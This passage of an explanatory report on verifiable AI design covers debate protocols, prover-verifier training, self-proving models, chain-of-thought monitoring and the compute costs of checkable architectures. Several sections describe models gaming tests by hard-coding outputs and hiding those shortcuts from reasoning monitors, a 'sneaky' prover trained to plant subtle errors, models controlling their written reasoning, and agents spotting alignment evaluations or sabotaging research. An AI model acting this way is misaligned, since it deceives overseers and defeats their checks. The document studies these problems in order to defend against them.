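One of the first two statements must be false, but the honest debater couldn't tell which without finding out where the factor lies. Barnes and Christiano don't think this argument would fool a judge. But in the physics debates, they saw no way to tell the obfuscated arguments from honest ones, which were also long and depended on many steps.

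Random checks are unlikely to find a single mistake in a long argument. If one step of a 1,000-step argument is wrong, a judge who checks 20 steps has a 2% chance of finding it. Random checks work much better on a robust argument, whose conclusion fails only if many steps are wrong. If at least 100 of the 1,000 steps must be wrong for the conclusion to fail, 20 random checks will find a mistake in a failed argument about 88% of the time. Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate can establish only arguments that are small enough or robust enough for this kind of search, and that many important decisions have no such argument.

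*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) partly answers the problem by changing who has to find the flaw. One model, the prover, splits its claim into subclaims, and another, the estimator, only gives each subclaim a probability. The prover must then pick one of these probabilities and say whether it is too high or too low. For RSA-2048, the estimator could give each of the two statements a probability of 50%. To object, the prover would have to know where the factor is. If it doesn't, the estimator wins and the false conclusion fails. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can win on average with about as much computation as a dishonest prover uses. They revised the proof in July 2026 after finding an error in the original definition of a stable argument.

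With this protection, an honest prover is sure to win only if the argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of its subclaims don't affect the conclusion. A correct argument that depends delicately on many subclaims will lose, because the judge can't tell it from an obfuscated one.

A follow-up by Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, gives a simpler protocol with stronger guarantees, which hold for every question and not only on average. Suppose a claim is true if most of the papers in a field are correct and support it, and a debater says that two-thirds do. If the claim is false, at most half do, so at least a quarter of the papers she cites don't belong on her list, and an opponent who checks one at random has at least that chance of catching her. If she says that 50 papers out of 99 support the claim, a single bad paper would overturn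 it, and the opponent might have to check all 50 to find it. Under the new rules, he can object that the argument is too sensitive, and she loses.

If every subclaim again rests on 99 others in the same way, there are 970,299 subclaims three levels down. One debate catches a false claim with a probability of at least (1/4)³, or 1 in 64, so 200 debates catch it about 96% of the time. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better if it can only ask for human verdicts and can't use any pattern in them.

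These results are theorems, and neither paper tests the protocols on language models. The protocols also offer little for a long chain in which every step must be right, because that is the most sensitive kind of argument. A person or program has to check nearly every step of such a chain, which is practical for moves in a puzzle but much harder for steps that need human judgment.

### Calls, messages and delay

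Besides a few points of accuracy, decomposition costs extra computation. Voting multiplied the calls in the Tower of Hanoi experiment by at least three, to more than 3 million. Passing messages adds to the bill as well. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) counts each message twice, because one worker has to write it and another has to read it. For a chain with L handoffs, x tokens of work at each stage and messages of m tokens, the total is about

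(L + 1) · x + 2 · m · L.

Eleven steps of 2,000 tokens each, with a 500-token message at each of the ten handoffs, use 22,000 tokens for work and 10,000 for communication. This counts each message twice, once when it is written and once when it is read. A coordinator that directs several workers over several rounds adds more tokens. According to *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), the number of calls grows with the number of workers multiplied by the number of rounds. Three workers and two rounds would take about six times as many calls as one worker, plus the coordinator's calls.

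Token counts don't measure delay. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (2026) reports that tasks for several agents took the longest despite using a moderate number of tokens. This is weak evidence, because the single agents had different tasks. Whether the steps can run at the same time probably matters more. Twelve workers can count twelve months of overdoses at once, but each move in the Tower of Hanoi must wait for the previous one. At two seconds a move, the 20-disk puzzle would take 24 days, even if the system collected votes in parallel.

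If people do the checking, their labour is the largest cost. Ought collected 1,552 judgments to assess 49 claims, or about 32 per claim, when one person could have read the review. That much checking makes sense only for work too long for one person to read. A developer can also hand the checking to a weaker model and train the system to write answers that model can follow.

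## Training models to give answers a weaker checker can follow

Rewarding a language model only for right answers can make its solutions harder to check even as they become more accurate. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) showed this at OpenAI in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, using a model from the GPT-4 family and grade-school maths problems. During training, the model began to solve each problem several times within one solution, and its text eventually became largely unintelligible, though the answers were still correct. Human contractors, who had 45 seconds per solution, reliably judged solutions written before this training but were slower and less accurate with later ones, especially on problems that the model often got wrong.

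Kirchner and colleagues call the lost quality "legibility". To preserve it, they trained a strong model, the prover, to write solutions that a much smaller model, the verifier, could check. They then tested whether people also found those solutions easier to check.

### A helpful role and a sneaky one

The verifier reads a problem and a solution and scores how likely the solution is to be correct. The prover has two roles, helpful and sneaky, and the training program picks one at random for each problem and names it in the prompt. In both roles, the prover should write a solution that the verifier accepts, but the solution should be correct in the helpful role and wrong in the sneaky role.

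Suppose the problem is to find the total output of a pump that gives 4 units in the first hour and twice as much in the second. A helpful solution adds 4 and 8 to get 12. A sneaky one might double 4 and give 8 as the total. The arithmetic is right, but 8 is only the second hour's output. The sneaky prover's early solutions often contained several obvious mistakes, while its later ones tended to have a single subtle flaw.

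Each round of training starts with a fresh verifier, which learns to score right solutions above wrong ones using examples from the original prover and the provers of earlier rounds. A fresh copy of the prover then trains against that verifier. Only the collection of solutions carries over to the next round, so five rounds take roughly five times as much training as one.

To calculate the reward, the program takes several solutions to the same problem and subtracts their average score from each one's score. If a solution scores above the average, its reward is the difference when it fits the role and minus the difference when it doesn't. A solution at or below the average gets −1. Here are the rewards four solutions would get in each role.

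| Solution | Verifier's score | Score minus average | Reward if helpful | Reward if sneaky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and clear | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| Wrong but persuasive | 2 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Correct but garbled | 1 | −0.5 | −1 | −1 |
| Obviously wrong | 0 | −1.5 | −1 | −1 |

In the helpful role, the correct but garbled solution deliberately earns less reward than the persuasive wrong one. Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that put correctness first, but the verifier did not steadily become harder to fool. They suspect the two roles developed different styles, which let the verifier tell the roles apart without checking the maths.

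### The legibility tax

Over the rounds, the helpful prover became more accurate, and the contractors judged its solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, its solutions were as legible as before training and much more often correct. The verifiers also became harder to fool. When the researchers trained separate attackers against them, verifiers with a hundredth of the prover's compute withstood every attack after the initial round. Those with a thousandth could still be vulnerable until round 4. The tests covered only three kinds of attack, so a verifier might not withstand others.

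The helpful prover was still less accurate than a model trained only for correctness, at 60% versus 80% according to Kim and Lee's *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026). Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a legibility tax.

The legibility tax doubles the number of wrong answers, but with a good checker, fewer of them could go undetected. Out of 100 problems, the more accurate model gets 20 wrong, and a user who can't follow its solutions might miss all 20 errors. The legible model gets 40 wrong. If a checker catches 30 of those and never rejects a right answer, the user accepts only 10 wrong answers but has no answer to 30 of the problems.

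How well the method works depends on the size of the verifier. Training became unstable when the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute. When the two had equal compute, training produced accurate solutions that were hard to read, possibly because a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier like itself. Verifiers with about a thousandth to a sixtieth of the prover's compute worked, though Kirchner and colleagues did not tune the settings for every size.

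The training may also make the sneaky prover's mistakes harder for people to spot. The contractors found them harder to spot as training went on, though this was in a pilot study with design flaws. The two provers are one network with different prompts, so a developer who deploys the helpful prover also deploys the sneaky one's weights.

All these results come from a single set of fairly easy problems with known answers. Training relies on those answers to tell right solutions from wrong ones, but people most need help with questions whose answers nobody knows. Kirchner and colleagues expect legibility to carry over to such questions if models are trained on varied subjects, but they did not test this.

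### Separating the solution from the explanation

Kirchner and colleagues thought they might have overestimated the tax, because the same text had to serve as both the model's working and its explanation. They suggested training one model to find the answer and another to explain it.

Kim and Lee trained a solver only for correctness, then trained a translator to rewrite its solutions in a checkable form without changing the answer. The translator also has a sneaky role, in which it is given the right answer so that it can argue for a different one. The solver answered 57.0% of 1,024 test problems correctly, and the translator 56.9%. A model they trained with a version of the original method reached only 22.3%.

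This nearly eliminates the loss of accuracy, but Kim and Lee did not test whether people could check the translated solutions more easily. They report only that the solutions generally became shorter and more structured. The figure of 22.3% also probably overstates the advantage over the original method. Kim and Lee acknowledge that their version of that method did not let the model reason before writing its solution, which could be another main cause of the gap.

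A translator also requires more computation, because a second model has to write out every solution. The translator's explanation may have little to do with how the solver found the answer. That is acceptable if the reader only wants to know whether the total is 12, but not if they want to know what the solver was doing.

### Models that prove single answers

A trained verifier might still accept a mistake that nobody has trained it to recognise. Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, replace it with a fixed program that people write and analyse themselves. A self-proving model gives an answer and then responds to the program's questions until the program accepts or rejects the answer. This exchange is an interactive proof, and the program must have two properties:

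- Completeness: some honest prover can always convince it of the right answer.
- Soundness: no prover, however powerful, can convince it of a wrong answer with a probability above a small number s.

Some proofs need no questions. Suppose a model says that the largest whole number that divides both 84 and 60 is 12. As proof, it supplies the numbers −2 and 3. The program checks that 12 divides both 84 and 60, and that

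84 · (−2) + 60 · 3 = 12.

Any number that divides both 84 and 60 must also divide 84 × (−2) + 60 × 3, which equals 12, so it can't be larger than 12. If the model had answered 6, no whole numbers would have worked in place of −2 and 3, because the sum is always a multiple of 12. Here s is zero.

Other proofs rely on questions the model can't predict. Suppose a model must prove that two computer networks are wired differently, meaning that no relabelling of the machines turns one into the other. The checking program secretly picks one network at random, shuffles its labels and asks the model which one it was. A capable enough model can always answer correctly if the wiring differs, but can only guess if it is the same. The chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is about one in a million.

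This check applies to the specific answer a user has, whereas benchmark scores give only an average. If the program accepts a model's answers on 90% of questions and s is 1%, the model must be right on at least 89% of questions. If it is wrong on the other 11%, the program accepts a wrong answer on at most about 0.1% of all questions.

Amit and colleagues propose two ways to train such models. In the first, the model learns to imitate exchanges that the program accepted. Developers can sometimes collect these by starting from the solution. For example, multiplying two known primes gives a factoring problem whose answer they already have. In the second, the model produces its own exchanges and learns only from those the program accepts. A model that never succeeds has nothing to learn from, so Amit and colleagues suggest starting with imitation.

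Their experiments cover only a simple arithmetic task, and their proof that imitation works relies on simplifying assumptions that may not hold in practice. They report, however, that other developers have widely adopted training of the second kind for full-scale language models. A checker used in training gives users a proof of each answer only if it also runs on each new answer, without being given the solution.

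As with proofs about software, someone has to define exactly what counts as a right answer. In theory, interactive proofs exist for a very large class of yes-or-no problems, but an honest prover may need an impractical amount of computation. The model may also know an answer that it can't prove. It could correctly answer 12 but supply the wrong two numbers as proof, and a user who relies only on answers the verifier accepts would lose a correct one. The guarantee also assumes, as the classical theory does, that the verifier carries out every check exactly. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that this may not hold when the verifier is a person, who can make mistakes.

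### Penalising what a model writes in its reasoning

Developers can look for problems by reading a model's chain of thought. For instance, a model asked to repair a program might write that it will hard-code the expected test outputs. Developers' training choices partly determine whether such admissions appear in the model's reasoning.

A model penalised for a plan that mentions a shortcut can avoid the penalty either by dropping the shortcut or by not mentioning it. Suppose the model earns 1 point for passing the tests and loses 2 points for mentioning a shortcut, and that an honest repair passes 40% of the time while a shortcut always passes.

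| What the model does | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Tries an honest repair | 0.4 |
| Takes the shortcut and mentions it | −1 |
| Takes the shortcut silently | 1 |

Training therefore favours taking the shortcut without disclosing it. The forum post on Steerling-8B raised the same worry about the model's concept labels. *The Most Forbidden Technique* discusses OpenAI research in which models under enough pressure learned to write reasoning that hid their intentions.

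In its safety report on Gemini 4 Argon, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), Google analysed an existing training run to estimate the effect of training on the written reasoning. Over the run, words related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but features of the solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

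If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The number the model did not mention would have grown from about 11 to 46, while the number it mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80. A developer who counted only suspicious words would have concluded that the problem had shrunk by more than half, when it had grown.

This was a small run and not part of any production model. In a comparable run where the grading ignored the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start, which suggests that the pressure on the reasoning caused the change. With that pressure, the model still mentioned nearly two-thirds of its shortcuts at the end, so its reasoning had become less informative but not useless.

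### What developers give up to keep reasoning readable

Developers who leave the reasoning out of the reward lose a useful training signal. In OpenAI's research, light training against a monitor that read the reasoning produced agents that were more capable and better behaved. It is hard to know when to stop this training, because a drop in suspicious reasoning looks the same whether the model has stopped taking shortcuts or stopped mentioning them. Developers who leave the reasoning out can still penalise shortcuts they find in the finished work, but they will miss some that the reasoning would have revealed.

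A model's reasoning can become unreadable even when training doesn't target it directly, as happened with the OpenAI model that was rewarded only for correct answers. Prover-verifier training prevents this by rewarding convincing reasoning, but Kirchner and colleagues warn that such pressure could encourage a model to hide its intentions. A separate translator avoids that pressure, but the solver's own reasoning may still become unreadable.

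Models also differ in how well they can control what they write in their reasoning. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro does this better than any current model, and that nobody knew this when Google released the model because the benchmark for this ability did not exist yet. The ability makes the absence of suspicious reasoning less reassuring, though it doesn't show that a model hides anything.

A more drastic change is to let the model do more of its reasoning without writing it down. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026), TechCrunch reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's Astra model would use recurrent depth. A model with recurrent depth generally runs some of its layers repeatedly before it produces the next token. The extra computation stays in the model's activations, so nobody can read it as text. In *Red Alert*, Marcus (2026) objects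 that such techniques may make monitoring difficult or impossible.

Activations appeal to developers because they can hold far more information than words. A token from a vocabulary of 50,000 carries at most about 16 bits. A hidden state of 4,096 numbers, the size in Steerling-8B, takes up about 65,000 bits at 16 bits per number. The model may not be able to use most of that capacity, so the difference is weak evidence of how much better it would reason using activations.

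To measure what developers give up by avoiding recurrent depth, researchers would need to train large models with and without it at equal compute, and nobody seems to have published such a comparison. Radhakrishnan and colleagues found that an early Claude model was more accurate with written reasoning than with no reasoning, but they did not test a model that could reason at length without writing.

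## Comparing the costs and choosing a design

Checkable designs have different drawbacks, such as person-years spent on proofs or points of accuracy lost, so they can't be ranked on one scale. The table gives each drawback in the unit researchers used to measure it. A comparison is matched if the checkable and ordinary systems differ in little except the design, and unmatched if they also differ in other ways, such as their training data.

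| Design | What becomes checkable | Largest system shown | Measured cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gatekeeper with a world model | Each permitted action is safe enough, according to the model | Fairly simple systems in aviation, railways and vehicles | None measured; it blocks some safe actions and takes modelling labour | Argument only |
| Software with a proof | The program meets its specification | seL4, about 10,000 lines of C | Eleven person-years of proof before AI could help; messages 10% slower | Unmatched |
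| Network trained for proofs | Small input changes don't alter the label | 138 million parameters, for a few questions | 9.5 points of accuracy on small photos, or over 31 for larger changes | Matched for 9.5, unmatched for 31 |
| Transparent model for tables | The whole calculation | Tables with named columns | None in a 2018 credit contest; perhaps 2.6 points against the newest opaque models | Same data for the contest, indirect for the rest |
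| Concept bottleneck for images | Which named concepts led to the label | 200 bird species | 2.4 points on birds, none on X-rays; up to 1.3 million labels | Matched |
| Concept layer in a language model | Each concept's share of a word's score | 8 billion parameters | Very roughly 3 to 8 times the compute in small models; unknown at full size | Paired small models; unmatched at full size |
| Language model with few connections | Circuits for simple behaviours | Tens of millions of nonzero weights | 100 to 1,000 times the compute, to train and to run | Matched on capability, but a rough range |
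| Removable modules | The model lacks a chosen subject | 5 billion parameters | 1.05 times the compute for general knowledge, 1.6 for related subjects | Matched, at 254 million parameters |
| Separate steps | Each step of the reasoning | A million moves in a puzzle | 3 to 4 points of accuracy; at least three times the calls with voting | Matched for accuracy |
| Answers for a weaker checker | The solution to one problem | A GPT-4-family model on school maths | 20 points of accuracy | Matched |

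For language models, the designs with the lowest measured costs leave most of the network opaque. Training a network with few connections comes closest to revealing how it computes, but has by far the highest cost.

The table also leaves out most of the labour of reading a model. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* reports that each of the three circuits studied by hand took roughly a researcher-day, and the team chose the tasks for these circuits because they looked simple. At that rate, explaining 1,000 simple behaviours would take about four person-years.

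### Turning compute into years

Suppose that a checkable model needs k times as much compute as an ordinary one, and that developers' training budgets grow g-fold each year. A developer of checkable models with the same budget as its rivals will match today's ordinary model after t years, when g^t = k. The delay is therefore

t = ln k / ln g.

According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, training compute for frontier language models has grown 5-fold a year since 2020. The second column below uses that rate.

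| Compute multiplier | Compute grows 5-fold a year | Compute grows 3.6-fold a year | Compute grows 5-fold and software improves 10-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 11 days | 14 days | 5 days |
| 3 | 8 months | 10 months | 3 months |
| 11 | 1.5 years | 1.9 years | 7 months |
| 100 | 2.9 years | 3.6 years | 1.2 years |
| 1,000 | 4.3 years | 5.4 years | 1.8 years |

The third column allows for a slowdown. Epoch AI estimates that the length of training runs has grown about 1.4-fold a year, and that runs will reach a practical limit of about nine months around 2027. Once runs stop getting longer, growth would fall from 5-fold to about 3.6-fold a year, unless developers add chips faster. At the slower rate, every multiplier amounts to a longer delay.

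The last column adds software progress, meaning better algorithms and data that reduce the compute needed for a given capability. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 50-fold, though its author calls the evidence "pretty shoddy". If checkable models benefit as much as ordinary ones, the two rates multiply to 50-fold a year. Across the 80% interval, a model that needs 100 times as much compute is delayed by between 10 months and 2 years. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a higher estimate of 60-fold, which would barely shorten the 10-month delay.

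Faster software progress lengthens the delay if checkable models can't use it. Each year then adds ln 10 / ln 50, or about 0.59 years, to it. A model that starts 1.2 years behind would be 4.1 years behind after five years.

Checkable models can probably use much of the progress in pretraining. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with data and model designs from different years. Between 2019 and 2025, better data made training 12 times as efficient and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient, and the two gains were mostly independent. If a checkable model used all the new data but none of the new designs, its multiplier would therefore rise over those six years, for example from 100 to 370. Patel and Han warn that data quality may matter less for large models. They also think the new designs were valuable mainly because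 they made very large training runs workable, and developers might have to repeat some of that engineering for an unusual architecture.

A multiplier can also change with scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the progress it measured to the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer. According to Epoch AI, the paper found the transformer to be 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If a checkable design fell behind at the same rate, its multiplier would nearly double each time compute grew fivefold. Measurements on small models can't rule this out for sparse models or concept layers.

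A gap in loss can be converted directly into a delay, without first converting it into compute. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, by Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) for the AI evaluation organisation METR, analyses figures that OpenAI published for its own models. Their loss fell by about 0.022 nats a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. A gap of 0.05 nats on the same text therefore means a delay of about four months at the new rate, compared with 2.3 years at the old one. The faster pace may not last. In *gw's Shortform*, the forum writer gw (2026) argues that OpenAI was catching up after failing to scale up pretraining for two years.

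Delays estimated from loss also leave out the effect of later training. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) gives figures from Anthropic in which two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on a capability index. The difference came from training after the stage that the loss measures. Two designs with equal loss could respond differently to that training, and the multipliers in the table don't account for this.

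The formula also doesn't apply to running costs, because developers can spend more on training each year, but a user won't pay 100 times as much for an answer. Epoch AI reports that chip performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023. At that rate, cheaper chips alone would take about 11.5 years to offset a 100-fold increase in running costs.

### How the setting changes the cost

Developers of general assistants compete directly on capability, so delay matters most to them. The best score on Epoch AI's capability index rises by about 14 points a year, so a delay of 2.9 years would put a developer about 40 points behind. Few customers would choose an assistant that far behind, but a delay of 11 days would be hard to notice.

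A manufacturer of medical devices has a fixed task and often a small network. If training the network costs $50, making it 1,000 times more expensive adds a one-time cost of only about $50,000. Lost accuracy is much more serious because it affects patients. A classifier that is robust to tiny changes in an X-ray but misreads ten more X-rays in every hundred could easily do more harm than good.

Infrastructure operators keep equipment for a long time and can spread the cost of proof over many sites. A $3 million kernel used in 1,000 substations for ten years costs $300 per substation per year. A 10% slowdown in message passing is acceptable if the controller still responds in time. Operators lose more when a conservative proof leaves capacity unused.

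### What developers and regulators have accepted

Leading developers have made some sacrifices for safety, but not yet to give a frontier model a checkable design. According to The Rupture Brief, OpenAI's leaders wrote that the company paused the training and evaluation of its top models in September 2026 "at a real competitive cost". This is the company's own description. A pause is also temporary, whereas an architecture that reduces capability would affect every model built with it.

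In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the company's loss figures while acknowledging that they help competitors. Pachocki wants developers to compare models by their loss and use the comparison to set shared safety standards. As Kaplan (2026) describes the proposal in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, developers would adopt common limits on capability and would not cross a limit until they had improved their ability to understand and monitor AI to an agreed standard.

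An agreement like this could make a checkable design worthwhile. If an opaque model had to wait a year at a limit, a design that met the standard at once but needed three times the compute would end up about four months ahead. But the limits would be difficult to enforce. Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, notes that loss doesn't capture later training, and The Rupture Brief reports his warning that developers would do more of that training instead. He also points out that each company measures loss on its own code, and suggests placing outside evaluators inside the companies.

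Other decisions suggest that developers are less willing to give up capability for verifiability. OpenAI reportedly planned to use recurrent depth in Astra, which moves some reasoning out of readable text. Anthropic has not used removable modules in its production models, although the measured loss of capability was small. That loss may not be the reason, however, because nobody knows whether the modules would stay separate through later training.

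Public bodies have differed in whether they favour verifiable systems. DARPA paid for verified software in military vehicles, and the drafters of a European security standard agreed to recognise proofs after an early draft had left them out. But US courts adopted COMPAS although nobody outside the company that made it could inspect its formula. None of these cases shows how much capability a regulator would give up in a general-purpose model to make it verifiable.

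### A procedure for choosing

A developer can choose a design in six steps:

1. Name the property, and the person or program that will check it.
2. Ask whether anyone can state the property mathematically.
3. Ask whether a small component can guarantee it, as one line of code guarantees the pump's dose limit.
4. Pick the least costly design that makes the check possible.
5. Before training, choose a matched baseline and a test that could show the structure to be false.
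6. Run both. If the cost is too high or the structure fails the test, choose another design or a narrower property.

The baseline should have the same data, compute and tuning effort as the checkable system. Guide Labs trained closely matched baselines for its small models but not for Steerling-8B.

The test depends on the design. For a concept bottleneck, the developer can try to predict one concept from the scores of unrelated ones. A circuit should keep working when random parts of the network outside it are switched off, and a model should be slow to relearn a deleted subject when retrained. If a model's answer depends on its written steps, inserting a mistake in them should change the answer. The developer should also set the pass mark in advance, because it is easy to choose a flattering one after seeing the results.

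### A loan-scoring model

A lender wants to give each rejected applicant the exact reasons and to guarantee that a higher income never raises the predicted risk if everything else stays the same. The guarantee is easy to state mathematically, and an additive model can satisfy both requirements. The reasons are the values the model adds up. Income affects only one curve, so a program can prove the guarantee by checking that the curve never rises. If the model also has a term for income and debt together, the program must check that term for every level of debt.

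The baseline should be the best opaque models, such as CatBoost and TabPFN-3, trained on the same applications and tested on later ones. If the lender makes 10,000 loans a year, loses $4,000 on each default, and the opaque model would prevent 30 more defaults a year than the transparent one, transparency costs $120,000 a year. The lender can compare that sum with what it would spend on explaining and defending the opaque model's decisions.

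The contributions shown for an additive model are the ones it actually sums, but a column's name can still be misleading. For example, "years at current address" may largely indicate age. The lender can test this by trying to predict whether applicants are over 60 from the values of that column's curve alone. An AUC well above 0.5 would mean that the stated reason is partly a proxy for age.

The lender could also let the additive model decide and use an opaque model only to flag applications for a person to review. This might recover some of the lost accuracy, but nobody could fully explain why the opaque model flagged one application and not another. In either arrangement, the data may contain errors, and the lender never learns whether the people it rejected would have repaid.

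### A power-grid controller

A grid operator wants an AI to plan power flows without overloading any line, even when equipment fails. The limits are numerical and the physics is well understood, so a verified gatekeeper can enforce the limits while the planner stays opaque. The operator could instead verify the planner's neural network directly, since tools have proved properties of power-grid neural networks with up to 680,000 parameters. But the operator would then need a new proof after each retraining, whereas the gatekeeper's proof remains valid for any planner.

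Suppose a line can carry 100 megawatts and now carries 80. The world model predicts the flow to within 8 megawatts. If the planner proposes a change that would add 15, the flow could reach

80 + 15 + 8 = 103,

so the gatekeeper blocks it. The largest increase it can allow is 12, although the line has room for 20. The capability cost is therefore 8 megawatts, and a model accurate to within 4 would halve it.

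The proof must also cover what happens after a refusal. If rising demand could push the flow above 100 without any action by the planner, doing nothing is unsafe, and the gatekeeper needs a different default, such as starting a reserve generator elsewhere.

To get a baseline, the operator can run the same planner without the gatekeeper through the same simulated year, then compare fuel costs and count the blocked actions. The operator can test the structure against real measurements. If a working sensor shows a flow more than 8 megawatts from the prediction, the model's error bound is false and the guarantee no longer holds. The operator should deliberately look for such cases, for instance during storms and equipment failures.

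Even if the bound holds, the proof doesn't cover faulty sensors or hazards missing from the model. The planner's choices may also be safe but wasteful. Formally verified software can stop other programs from changing the gatekeeper, but it can't stop someone with physical access to the switches.

### A general research agent

A research agent is a language model that plans and runs experiments with little supervision. Its developer might want to check that it uses only the computers and data it's allowed to, that its results are correct, and that it isn't secretly sabotaging the work.

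Permissions can be stated mathematically, and a small component can enforce them. The developer can run the agent in a compartment on a verified kernel, with a gatekeeper on every connection to the outside. This works however capable the agent is, as long as the hardware and the list of permissions are sound.

Checking correctness requires several methods. A proof checker can confirm a theorem, and a separate program can rerun an experiment from the recorded code and data. For a long argument, the developer can have different models or people check individual steps. Passing tests is not enough for code. METR's *Notes* reports that maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests of a standard coding benchmark.

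Nobody has a mathematical definition of sabotage that covers open-ended research, and no small component can rule sabotage out. Training the agent with few connections would put it years behind its competitors without making its goals readable. A concept layer would reveal the topics behind its words but might miss a plan. That leaves monitoring and post-hoc audits, which are weakening. In a study that METR describes, agents examined 19 alignment evaluations and 36 capability evaluations, and recent models were increasingly able to tell the two apart. In another study, light fine-tuning raised four models' average score for controlling what they write in their reasoning from 2.9% to 8.8%.

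The matched baseline is the same model with the same token budget, working without separate steps or outside checks. The developer can compare it with the structured agent on problems with known answers. The developer can also test the structure by planting mistakes in the agent's intermediate results and seeing whether the checkers find them. If they catch all 60 planted mistakes, the miss rate is below about 5% with 95% confidence. That figure applies only to mistakes like the planted ones, and an agent that wanted to hide something would choose a different kind.

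The developer can therefore limit the agent's access and check many of its results, but cannot establish that the agent is trustworthy. The developer should grant only the permissions it would give an agent that might misuse them.

### Combining designs

Most practical systems will combine an opaque network with a part that someone can check.

| Combination | What someone can check | What remains unverified |
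|---|---|---|
| Opaque planner behind a proved gatekeeper | Permitted actions meet the specification within the model | The model's accuracy, the sensors and the quality of the plans |
| Opaque code writer with a proof checker | The program meets its specification | Whether the specification matches what the user wants |
| Opaque solver with a separate translator | The steps of the translated solution | How the solver found the answer |
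| Concept layer with removable modules | The concepts behind each word, and the loss of a deleted subject | The earlier layers, and knowledge a user supplies in the prompt |

If a developer combines a concept layer that triples compute with removable modules that multiply it by 1.05, the system would need about 3.2 times the original compute, assuming that neither affects the other. The two figures come from different models and experiments, so the developer would have to measure the combined increase directly.

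The connection between the parts also needs checking. Suppose the grid planner describes its action to the gatekeeper as "reduce the flow on line 4" but sends the equipment a command that opens the switch on line 5. The gatekeeper's proof would then cover an action that never happens. To prevent this, the gatekeeper has to check the command itself and be the only program that can send commands to the equipment.
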